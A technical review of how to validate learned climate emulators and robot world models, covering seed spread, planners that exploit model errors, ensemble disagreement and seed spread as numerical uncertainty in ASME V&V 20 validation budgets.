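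Four versions of the model, trained with different seeds, each ran for 1,000 years, or about 365,000 steps, with an average year of ocean conditions repeated throughout. All four runs were stable, and the average amount of water in the atmosphere stayed within 0.5% of the ERA5 value without drifting. The prescribed ocean probably helped, because it limits how far the air above it can drift. In separate ten-year runs, the time-average errors varied by less than 20% between seeds.

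The model can run stably and still get some statistics wrong. It produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ in their random noise. In weather forecasts, the ensemble's spread matches its error to within 4% from the third day on. Over decades, however, the spread is too small, and the observed annual global temperature falls outside the ensemble too often, because the model underestimates how much temperature varies from year to year.

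Longer training made the long runs worse, but this did not show up in shorter runs. The researchers continued the main training stage well beyond the 40 epochs they eventually used, and tested each seed from eight starting dates. The temperature error in five-year runs levelled off by epoch 20 for all four seeds. In 81-year runs, the error from the worst starting date kept growing and exceeded 1.5 K for two seeds by epoch 120. When the problem appeared also depended on the seed.

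They stopped training at 40 epochs because of this, even though the validation loss was still falling. The close agreement between the four seeds therefore applies to a training length chosen to suit the long runs. A wider network similarly gave better weather forecasts, but the error in its ten-year average temperature was 0.59 K, compared with 0.20 K for the released model.

A different error appeared when the researchers repeated the historical runs from 1940 with CO2 held at its 1940 level while the ocean warmed as observed. The global warming trend from 1980 to 2019 fell to about half of the ERA5 trend. This drop is too large to be physical, since a warmer ocean should warm the land even without extra CO2. The network had apparently learned to use CO2 as a shortcut for predicting land temperature. CO2 and ocean temperature rose together in the training data, so the usual historical test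 could not reveal the mistake.

The paper reports the fixed-CO2 test for only one of the four seeds. An earlier version of the model, ACE2-ERA5, shows the same failure, so the choice of seed is probably not the cause. But the size of the false CO2 effect may still vary between seeds, even if they agree on historical climate.

### Emulators in a changed climate

A second simulated climate can provide a more direct test. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on a preindustrial simulation from CESM2, a conventional climate model. They then gave it winds, heat flow and sunlight from the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. CESM2 had also simulated that period, so they could check the emulator's predicted changes against CESM2's. They also trained emulators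 on the mid-Holocene and tested them on preindustrial conditions. They used two seeds for each training climate and saved networks at many epochs.

The emulators reproduced much of the change near the surface and in the tropics but missed slow changes in the deep ocean. The usual test error did not identify the better networks. For most saved networks, the error in the average temperature of the training climate was between 0.18 and 0.36°C. Subel and Zanna compared this error with the response skill, the correlation between the emulator's pattern of temperature change and CESM2's. The rank correlations between error and skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to 0.7 in the Atlantic, whereas a useful test error would have a strongly negative correlation with skill.

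The two networks trained on the preindustrial climate from different seeds had skill of 0.44 to 0.67 and 0.64 to 0.70 in the Pacific during roughly the first fifty epochs, but this later fell to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. In the Atlantic, their skill fell to about zero. The networks trained on the mid-Holocene declined less. Subel and Zanna discovered the decline only by comparing the emulators with a simulation of the second climate, so someone without that simulation could easily have chosen a network with almost no skill.

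Repeated runs of one network were nearly identical even where they were wrong, so their agreement did not reveal the errors either. When Subel and Zanna started a network from five different ocean states, its predicted temperature changes typically differed by no more than 0.000006°C, whereas estimates from different 25-year periods of CESM2 varied by up to 0.045°C.

Simulations of other climates take a lot of computation, but every climate dataset contains different seasons. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained emulators on one season and tested them on the others. The emulators predict the effect of small-scale processes, such as clouds, on the larger-scale atmosphere. They trained 336 networks, one for each combination of seven designs, four regions, four seasons and three seeds.

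Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the study divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season itself. This ratio generally rose as the difference between the training and test seasons increased. The study also checked whether a change of season is a reasonable substitute for climate change by training 200 designs of small network to predict monthly rainfall. In three of the four regions, designs that generalized better to a new season also did better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The substitute was unreliable where climate change had altered conditions only slightly. The seasonal test measures single predictions, so it does not show whether an emulator would remain stable over a long run.

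### Counting seeds instead of forecasts

A trained climate emulator can produce thousands of forecasts, but they all share the errors of one network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, therefore treated the training seed as the independent unit in their statistical analysis. They studied the correction that ACE2 applies after each step to conserve air mass and moisture and to remove negative rainfall. Their main experiment used nine seeds, four months and seven starting dates per month, for a total of 252 forecasts for each setting. They averaged the results within each seed and based the significance tests on the nine resulting values.

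If a correction has no effect, there is a 1 in 512 chance that it will appear to improve the forecast in all nine seeds. Allowing for the experiment's 24 comparisons raises this probability to 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight seeds would have given 0.094, so nine was the smallest number that could produce a significant result. The correction improved the forecast significantly in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but only eight improvements met the thresholds for practical importance. The seeds cover only part of the variation from training, because every network started from the same released ACE2 model and received just 2,400 further updates.

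A separate experiment with three seeds showed that the ranking of two training methods can reverse as a forecast gets longer. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without the correction, then turned it off for all forecasts. Compared with the other networks, those trained with the correction had a rainfall error that was 60% higher after one day and 7% higher after three days, but 13% lower after ten days and 16% lower after 30. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the disadvantage would grow. The reversal was specific to rainfall, since the networks trained with the correction had larger errors in temperature and pressure patterns after ten days.

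The correction also makes some physical checks uninformative. In one test, 33% of the rainfall values were negative without the correction, and none were negative with it. A corrected forecast that contains no negative rainfall is therefore no evidence that the network has learned how rain works. To test the network itself, a modeller has to examine its output before the correction.

### Why planners find the model's errors

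A planner uses a world model to search for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. One common planner, the cross-entropy method, tries several hundred random action sequences and keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal. It then generates similar sequences and repeats the process.

An action sequence's predicted cost is its true cost plus the model's error, so a sequence can rank highly because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose 300 sequences have the same true cost and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The lowest predicted cost will then be, on average, about 2.9 standard deviations below the true cost. Researchers call this problem model exploitation. It resembles the bias from reporting only the best of many training runs, but the planner repeats the selection in every round of its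 search.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how further search affects planning success with released world models that predict learned features of future camera images. In the Wall task, the planner had to guide a moving object through a door between two rooms. They ran the current plan in a simulator after every round of search. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 64 of the 122 problems that at least one plan had solved.

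In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. On Wall, the predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.51. Limiting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of solved problems that were later lost on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference in a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the planner found misleading combinations of ordinary actions.

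Tian and colleagues reduced the failures by training a small network to infer the actions from two consecutive states, then penalizing plans whose actions did not match the predicted changes. The models predict one state for every five actions, so the network infers only the sum of the five. The penalty raised the success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time on the tasks they timed. Part of the original problem came from the training data, where some position labels did not match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

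Exploitation is hard to rule out in principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of strategies in the wrong order. It proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable if the set of possible strategies is large enough. The only exceptions are models that rank all strategies correctly or give them all the same value.

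A wrong ranking may not matter if the difference is small. The paper therefore also derives a safe planning horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any set of next states. A pair of strategies cannot differ by more than $g$ in one direction in the model and by more than $g$ in the other direction in reality, provided that the planning horizon is less than

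$$\sqrt{g/\delta}.$$

For $g=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the horizon is ten steps. Planning 100 steps ahead requires $\delta=0.0001$, so a horizon ten times longer requires a one-step error 100 times smaller. In practice, $\delta$ is hard to measure because it is a maximum over all states and actions.

### What ensemble disagreement misses

The most common warning of a bad prediction is disagreement between several trained networks. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes PETS, a method that plans with an ensemble of networks and treats strong disagreement as a sign that they are predicting outside their training data. Other planners subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward, which discourages plans that lead into unfamiliar conditions.

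In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement among networks tracks physical error. They trained three networks for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and measured the error in the block's position in simulator pixels. Under ordinary conditions, disagreement ranked one-step errors fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. When the networks ran on their own predictions, as they do during planning, the ranking fell to near chance.

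They then changed the physics partway through 200 simulated runs and gave the networks fresh observations before every prediction. The table shows how much each quantity changed compared with the same run without the intervention. The observed mismatch is the difference between the predicted and actual next image, measured in the model's learned features.

| Change | Physical error | Ensemble disagreement | Observed mismatch |
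|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction between the robot and the block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happened | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

Disagreement decreased on the slippery floor even though the physical error nearly tripled. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A lighting change, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

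Khan and Šiljak found that the networks made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would reveal a change in friction. All three networks therefore kept making similar predictions. The original released network had the same problem, so Khan and Šiljak's shorter training does not explain it. Adding more networks of the same design would probably not help, because they would all fail to use the same evidence.

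Other tests support using disagreement only near the training conditions. Vakalis found that disagreement ranks errors there but becomes less reliable further away. Khan and Šiljak also describe earlier work by Berger and colleagues on recurrent world models, in which long predictions drifted toward familiar-looking states. The networks agreed more in those states, even as the predictions moved further from the truth.

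### Does an accurate predictor have a coherent world model?

A network can predict the next item in a sequence accurately without keeping track of the situation that produced it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested this with networks trained on taxi routes and on the board game Othello. Two taxi routes that reach the same place on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. A network trained on random routes scored 100% when the test considered only the next turn, but 50% when it considered longer continuations, so it had not learned a consistent map.

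Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the networks' choices with other legal ones. An Othello network trained on synthetic games still played almost only legal moves after these detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players avoid many legal positions, so their games probably give a network less information about the rules.

Vakalis later applied a related test to world models for simulated robots. The test checks whether the model's internal state contains a quantity such as speed, and then whether the model correctly predicts how different actions change that quantity. Three versions of LeWorldModel passed the first check on a running robot, but their predictions of the actions' effects over five steps were worse than assuming no effect. The predicted change in the model's features looked broadly right, but the part related to speed pointed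 in almost the wrong direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

Not every model failed this severely. Five versions of another design predicted the effects about as poorly as assuming no effect. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, LeWorldModel's result depended on the seed. Two versions had $R^2$ values of 0.29 and 0.37 for the predicted effects, but a third had −0.87.

Accurate reward prediction can hide the same problem. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model that also learns to predict rewards. All five had similarly small reward errors, but the models that predicted the effects of actions less accurately performed worse on the running task. The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of the robot's motion, and its performance collapsed. The comparison covers only one task and five related models, so it does not show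 that larger models generally do worse.

### Evidence for a model without a governing equation

Without a governing equation, a model's accuracy can only be judged from observations of the real system. The closest substitute for a residual is the mismatch between a predicted observation and the next real one. In Khan and Šiljak's test, this mismatch rose in all three cases in the table. It can be measured only after the robot acts, so it can be used to stop the robot but not to approve a plan in advance.

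Frequent observations also limit error growth. With $L=1.1$, restarting from an exact observation every five steps keeps the error below $6.2\,\varepsilon$, compared with $1{,}160\,\varepsilon$ after 50 steps without a restart. But replanning from new observations does not prevent model exploitation. In the cube task, adding Tian and colleagues' check to replanning still raised the success rate from 70% to 81%.

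A modeller can test longer predictions by starting the model from held-out observations, running it on its own output for the full planning horizon, and comparing the results with recordings. For a chaotic system, the comparison should use the statistics that matter for the application. If a planner will use the model, the tests also need to include plans that the planner selected, because errors are likely to be larger on those plans than in ordinary recordings. If 300 independently chosen plans all succeed, the failure rate on similar tasks is below 1% with 95% confidence.

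Consistency checks can reveal errors without a recording of the correct outcome. Different routes to the same state should lead to the same predictions, planned actions should match the predicted movements, and uncorrected output should obey known conservation laws. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but a model can pass every check and still predict the wrong motion.

The argument for using a learned world model also needs experiments that separately vary conditions that changed together in the training data. For example, a climate researcher can hold CO2 fixed while the ocean warms, and a robotics team can change the floor without changing the lighting. Robot tests done only on a dry floor do not support using the model on a wet one.

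## Can the spread between seeds serve as the numerical uncertainty in a validation budget?

Seed spread can supply only part of the numerical uncertainty in a validation budget. It measures how much training runs differ, so it doesn't capture errors that every run shares. The budget comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) V&V 20 standard, which describes how to compare a simulation with an experiment. For a conventional simulation, the numerical term usually comes from a grid study. A modeller who replaces the solver with a trained network needs another source, and seed spread is an obvious candidate.

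### How V&V 20 compares a simulation with an experiment

ASME V&V 20, the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), deals with a specified quantity under the conditions of an actual experiment. Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* traces the method to a US Navy research programme of the late 1990s on whether designers could rely on flow simulations for new ships.

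Let $S$ be the simulated value and $D$ the measured one. Their difference is the comparison error, which combines four separate errors:

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D.$$

The engineer wants to know $\delta_{\text{model}}$, the error in the physical equations. The other three are also unknown, so the engineer estimates how large each is likely to be and combines the estimates:

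$$u_{\text{val}}^2 = u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2.$$

- $u_{\text{num}}$ is the numerical uncertainty, which comes from solving the equations inexactly.
- $u_{\text{input}}$ comes from uncertain inputs, such as material properties. If a 1% change in inflow speed changes the result by 0.5%, and the speed has an uncertainty of 4%, it contributes 2%.
- $u_D$ is the uncertainty of the measurement.

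Each $u$ is a standard uncertainty, an estimate of the standard deviation of the corresponding error. The squares add this way only if the errors are independent. If they are also normally distributed, $\delta_{\text{model}}$ lies within $E \pm 2u_{\text{val}}$ with about 95% confidence.

In a teaching example from ASME (2026), a simulation predicts that a projectile will travel 86.61 metres, but the measured range is 80.26 metres. The standard uncertainty is 6.52 metres for the simulation (numerical and input terms combined) and 2.01 metres for the measurement. $E$ is therefore 6.35 metres and $u_{\text{val}}$ is 6.82 metres, so the model error could be between about −7 and 20 metres.

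$E$ is a good estimate of the model error when it is much larger than $u_{\text{val}}$. When it is smaller, as here, the other errors may hide the model error. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure is not a pass/fail test. Increasing $u_{\text{val}}$ makes the comparison less informative and does not improve the model.

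The engineer has to convert a GCI to a standard uncertainty before using it in this budget. The validation procedure of the Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008) treats the GCI as a 95% band, which is twice the standard uncertainty if the errors are normally distributed. $u_{\text{num}}$ is therefore half the GCI. For example, a GCI of 0.63% gives a $u_{\text{num}}$ of about 0.31%.

The workshop procedure also defines numerical error as the part of the error that vanishes as the grid cells shrink. Errors that remain, such as those from a poor turbulence model, count as model error. A trained network has no cell size, so we cannot use this definition to classify its error as numerical or model error.

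### Putting seed spread into the budget

Suppose an engineer trains a surrogate with five seeds, and the five predictions have a standard deviation of 1%. The input uncertainty is 2% and the data uncertainty is 1.5%. If the engineer uses one of the five networks, the budget is

$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.7\%.$$

If the engineer uses the mean of the five predictions instead, the first term falls to $1\%/\sqrt5 = 0.45\%$ and $u_{\text{val}}$ falls to 2.5%. The change is small because the input and data terms dominate. With only five seeds, the true standard deviation could be as much as 2.9 times the measured one, which would raise $u_{\text{val}}$ for a single network to 3.8%.

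Now suppose that every network's prediction is 3% too high. The differences between seeds stay the same, so $u_{\text{val}}$ is still 2.7% for one network and 2.5% for the mean. Including the 3% as an uncertainty would raise these figures to 4.0% and 3.9%.

The 3% does enter $E$, where the engineer is likely to mistake it for model error. If the physical equations are exact, they will seem to be about 3% wrong. If they give a result 3% too low, the two errors cancel, and a poor physical model looks accurate.

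The table shows how often $E \pm 2u_{\text{val}}$ would contain the true model error when all seeds share the 3% error. It should contain it about 95% of the time.

| Input and data uncertainty | Prediction used | $u_{\text{val}}$ | Interval contains the model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1.5% | One network | 2.7% | 81% |
| 2% and 1.5% | Mean of five | 2.5% | 79% |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | One network | 1.2% | 33% |
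| 0.5% and 0.5% | Mean of five | 0.8% | 6% |

If the experiment is imprecise, the other uncertainties in the budget partly cover the error that the spread between seeds leaves out, but in a precise experiment the interval is usually wrong. Averaging several networks then makes the interval worse, because it narrows the interval without moving its centre.

### Seeds and rounding errors in brain scans

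Seed spread is still useful because a modeller can measure it for any network, even one without a governing equation. It also reflects optimization error, and a large spread proves that some of the runs have large errors.

Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Uncertain but Useful* that seed spread resembles the effect of small numerical errors during training. They retrained FastSurfer, a set of three neural networks that labels the regions of a brain scan. FastSurfer learns from the output of FreeSurfer, an older program that does the same job by conventional methods.

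They trained one group of networks with 15 different seeds. The order of the training examples stayed fixed, so the seed controlled only the initial weights and other random operations inside the network. For the other group they used Monte Carlo arithmetic, which adds a tiny random error to floating-point operations. It replaces a number $x$ with

$$x + 2^{e-t}\,\xi,$$

where $e$ is the exponent of $x$, $t$ is the number of binary digits of precision (24 in single precision), and $\xi$ is a random number between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A number just above 1 changes by at most about $6\times10^{-8}$.

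Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues then compared the networks' labels on scans of 32 people. For each brain region, they calculated the Dice score of every pair of runs. This score is twice the volume that both runs assign to the region, divided by the sum of the volumes that each assigns to it, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. They measured variability by the lowest score of any pair.

Regions that varied more between seeds also tended to vary more under rounding errors, with a rank correlation of 0.877. Rounding errors caused slightly more variability overall. The comparison used networks trained for only ten epochs, because Monte Carlo arithmetic is slow, but their Dice scores differed by only 4% from those of fully trained networks. Under rounding errors, FastSurfer was more variable than FreeSurfer in every cortical region. Among 33 deeper regions, it was more variable in 12 and less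 variable in three.

The study supports using seeds to find out, with less computation, which results are sensitive to rounding. The agreement is plausible because training can greatly amplify rounding errors. However, part of the correlation may simply reflect the size of the regions, since almost any disturbance will make small regions look less stable. For example, if two runs each label 100 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and agree on 90, the Dice score is 0.90, but if they each label 1,000 and agree on 990, it is 0.99.

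"Numerical uncertainty" also has a narrower meaning in this study than in V&V 20. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues measured how much the labels changed between runs, not how far they were from the correct ones. If FreeSurfer consistently misplaces a boundary, every network can learn the same mistake, and the Dice scores between runs will stay high.

### Why spread is only a lower limit on error

If $n$ networks make predictions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with mean $\bar f$, and the correct value is $y$, then

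$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

The left side, the networks' mean-square error, is the sum of the squared error of their mean and the squared spread. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least as large as the spread, but the spread doesn't limit how much larger it can be. If the spread is 1% and the error of the mean is 3%, the root-mean-square error is 3.2%.

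Spread would be a fair guide to error if the correct value behaved like the result of one more training run, but nothing in training ensures this. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$ across many test cases, the mean of a large ensemble has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

times the spread. The two are equal for $\rho=0.5$, but the error is three times the spread for $\rho=0.9$.

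Such correlations have several causes. A misleading pattern in the training data can affect every seed. The climate emulator's use of CO2 to predict land temperature is probably an example. Optimization error can also affect every run, as when all 2,000 of Xu and colleagues' single-precision runs failed.

The spread between seeds can even fall while the error rises. Suppose the mean prediction is correct and the spread is 1% of it. If the modeller then adds a penalty on large weights that makes every prediction 10% smaller, the spread falls to 0.9% of the correct value, but the error of the mean rises from zero to 10%. Khan and Šiljak's robot test on a slippery floor showed a similar effect.

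Adding seeds does not solve the problem. With more runs, the mean approaches the average result of the training procedure, whereas a sound grid method approaches the exact solution of the equations as the grid is refined. No known order of convergence relates seed spread to error, so halving the spread does not show that the error has halved.

### Spread and error in car aerodynamics

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how far the spread between seeds falls short of the error in a realistic engineering problem. They trained five networks, with different initial weights and data orders, to predict the pressure and friction on a car's surface. The training set contained 3,252 fastbacks (cars with a long sloping rear). The test sets contained 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (cars with a separate boot) and 100 estate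 cars.

On the new fastbacks, the errors were about three times as large as the spread. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the correct values contained 68%. The small number of networks explains only part of this shortfall. With five networks and normally distributed predictions, coverage would be about 85% even if the correct value were distributed like a sixth network's prediction.

The spread was better at showing where the errors were. Within each fastback, its rank correlation with the size of the error averaged 0.55. But it increased too little for unfamiliar shapes. The pressure error was 35% higher for estate cars than for fastbacks, while the spread was only 11% higher.

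Tangsali and colleagues used solver results for 100 other fastbacks to rescale the spread. Multiplying it by factors of 2.6 to 3.4 raised coverage to 95% for all three body styles. The solver results set the overall width of these intervals, and the seeds determine only how the width varies from place to place.

The correction may not carry over to other conditions. Tangsali and colleagues tested two other uncertainty methods on airfoils and corrected both in the same way. When the angle of attack went outside the training range, the errors were twice as large as predicted for one method and nearly five times as large for the other.

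A validation budget usually needs the uncertainty of a single quantity, such as drag. The modeller should calculate the drag from each network's complete prediction and take the spread of those values. Treating the errors at different surface points as independent changed the ensemble's drag uncertainty by a factor of 15 to 22. Even with this calculation, a bias that affects every car equally cannot help identify which cars have the largest drag errors.

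### A separate term for the surrogate

Instead of replacing the grid term, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, added a new one:

$$U_{\text{val}}^2 = U_{\text{num}}^2 + U_{\text{input}}^2 + U_D^2 + U_{\text{surr}}^2.$$

Capital letters stand for 95% bands instead of standard uncertainties. Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on airflow simulations to predict the lift and drag of an airfoil. They took $U_{\text{num}}$ from a grid study of the simulations. For $U_{\text{surr}}$, they trained and tested the network 100 times, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle of attack, and took the difference between the largest prediction and the mean.

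This difference is probably too small for a 95% band, because the largest of three to seven normally distributed values is on average only about 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. They also left out the input uncertainty for lack of time and resources.

The resulting bands missed most of the experimental data. Either an underestimated $U_{\text{surr}}$ or an error in the physical model could explain this. The surrogate's errors closely followed those of the simulations, so Kirsch and colleagues concluded that most of the discrepancy came from the simulations. In a later study of the same airfoil, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, they held back several points to test an estimate of the validation error itself.

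A separate term distinguishes solver error from network error, but it also makes double counting easier. Machine-learning researchers often call the spread between trained networks "model uncertainty". If a modeller enters a seed spread of 4% as $u_{\text{num}}$ and again as model uncertainty, the two entries combine to 5.7%, and the inflated budget may hide a real error in the physics.

The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis procedure warns of a similar problem when an uncertain parameter affects both the simulation and the processing of the measurements. Its effects may largely cancel in $E$, but the simple formula counts them twice. Training a surrogate partly on the experimental data could also correlate its errors with those in the measurements.

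Jakeman and colleagues also separate accuracy from sensitivity. Their 16 recommendations list tests of solution accuracy under verification and measurements of a model's sensitivities under "continuous credibility building".

### Other estimates for the numerical term

The alternatives to seed spread all use information from outside the set of training runs, either an equation or reference results.

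| Estimate | What it requires | Includes errors shared by all seeds? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed spread | Several training runs | No | Gives no upper limit on the error |
| Certified bound | A known equation and, for many equations, a stability constant | Yes | Can be far larger than the error |
| Held-out error against a finer simulation | New solver runs under the intended conditions | Yes, except errors shared with the solver | Describes typical cases, not each prediction |
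| Scaling fit | Networks of several sizes, with test data | Yes, except errors shared with the test data | Forecasts can be wrong by a large factor |

A certified bound $B$ is a limit, not a standard deviation, so it also has to be converted to a standard uncertainty. If every error between $-B$ and $B$ is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is $B/\sqrt3$, so a bound of 1% becomes 0.58%.

Held-out solver runs can reveal the shared error that seed spread misses. Suppose 25 runs on a finer grid show that the network is 3% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. Coleman assumes that engineers have already corrected any error whose sign and size they know, so the modeller should subtract the 3% and enter the remaining 1% in the budget, plus 0.2% for the uncertainty of the average. Without the correction, the uncertainty entered would have to be about 3.2%. The finer simulation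 also has a discretization error, which needs its own grid study.

The modeller can run the solver at the experimental conditions and measure how much the network's output differs from the solver's. A grid study then estimates the solver's own error, so no estimate from seeds is necessary. This is often feasible because a validation study has only a few experimental points. The comparison does not give the network's error under the many other conditions for which an engineer would want a surrogate.

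### What ASME has published on machine learning

By March 2026, ASME had not published a standard from VVUQ 70, its subcommittee for machine-learned models. None of the 11 documents listed in its brochure on verification, validation and uncertainty standards comes from VVUQ 70 (ASME, 2026). The subcommittee was scheduled to meet again in May 2026 (ASME, *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule*, 2026).

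Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlined a possible framework in a conference abstract, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. The framework covers machine-learned models that predict physical values. It starts from axioms that must be true of a credible model, and the assessor checks whether the evidence supports each one. Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case in which engineers know more than can be learned from the current data, so the framework could apply to them too. The abstract gives no method for calculating $u_{\text{num}}$ from a trained network.
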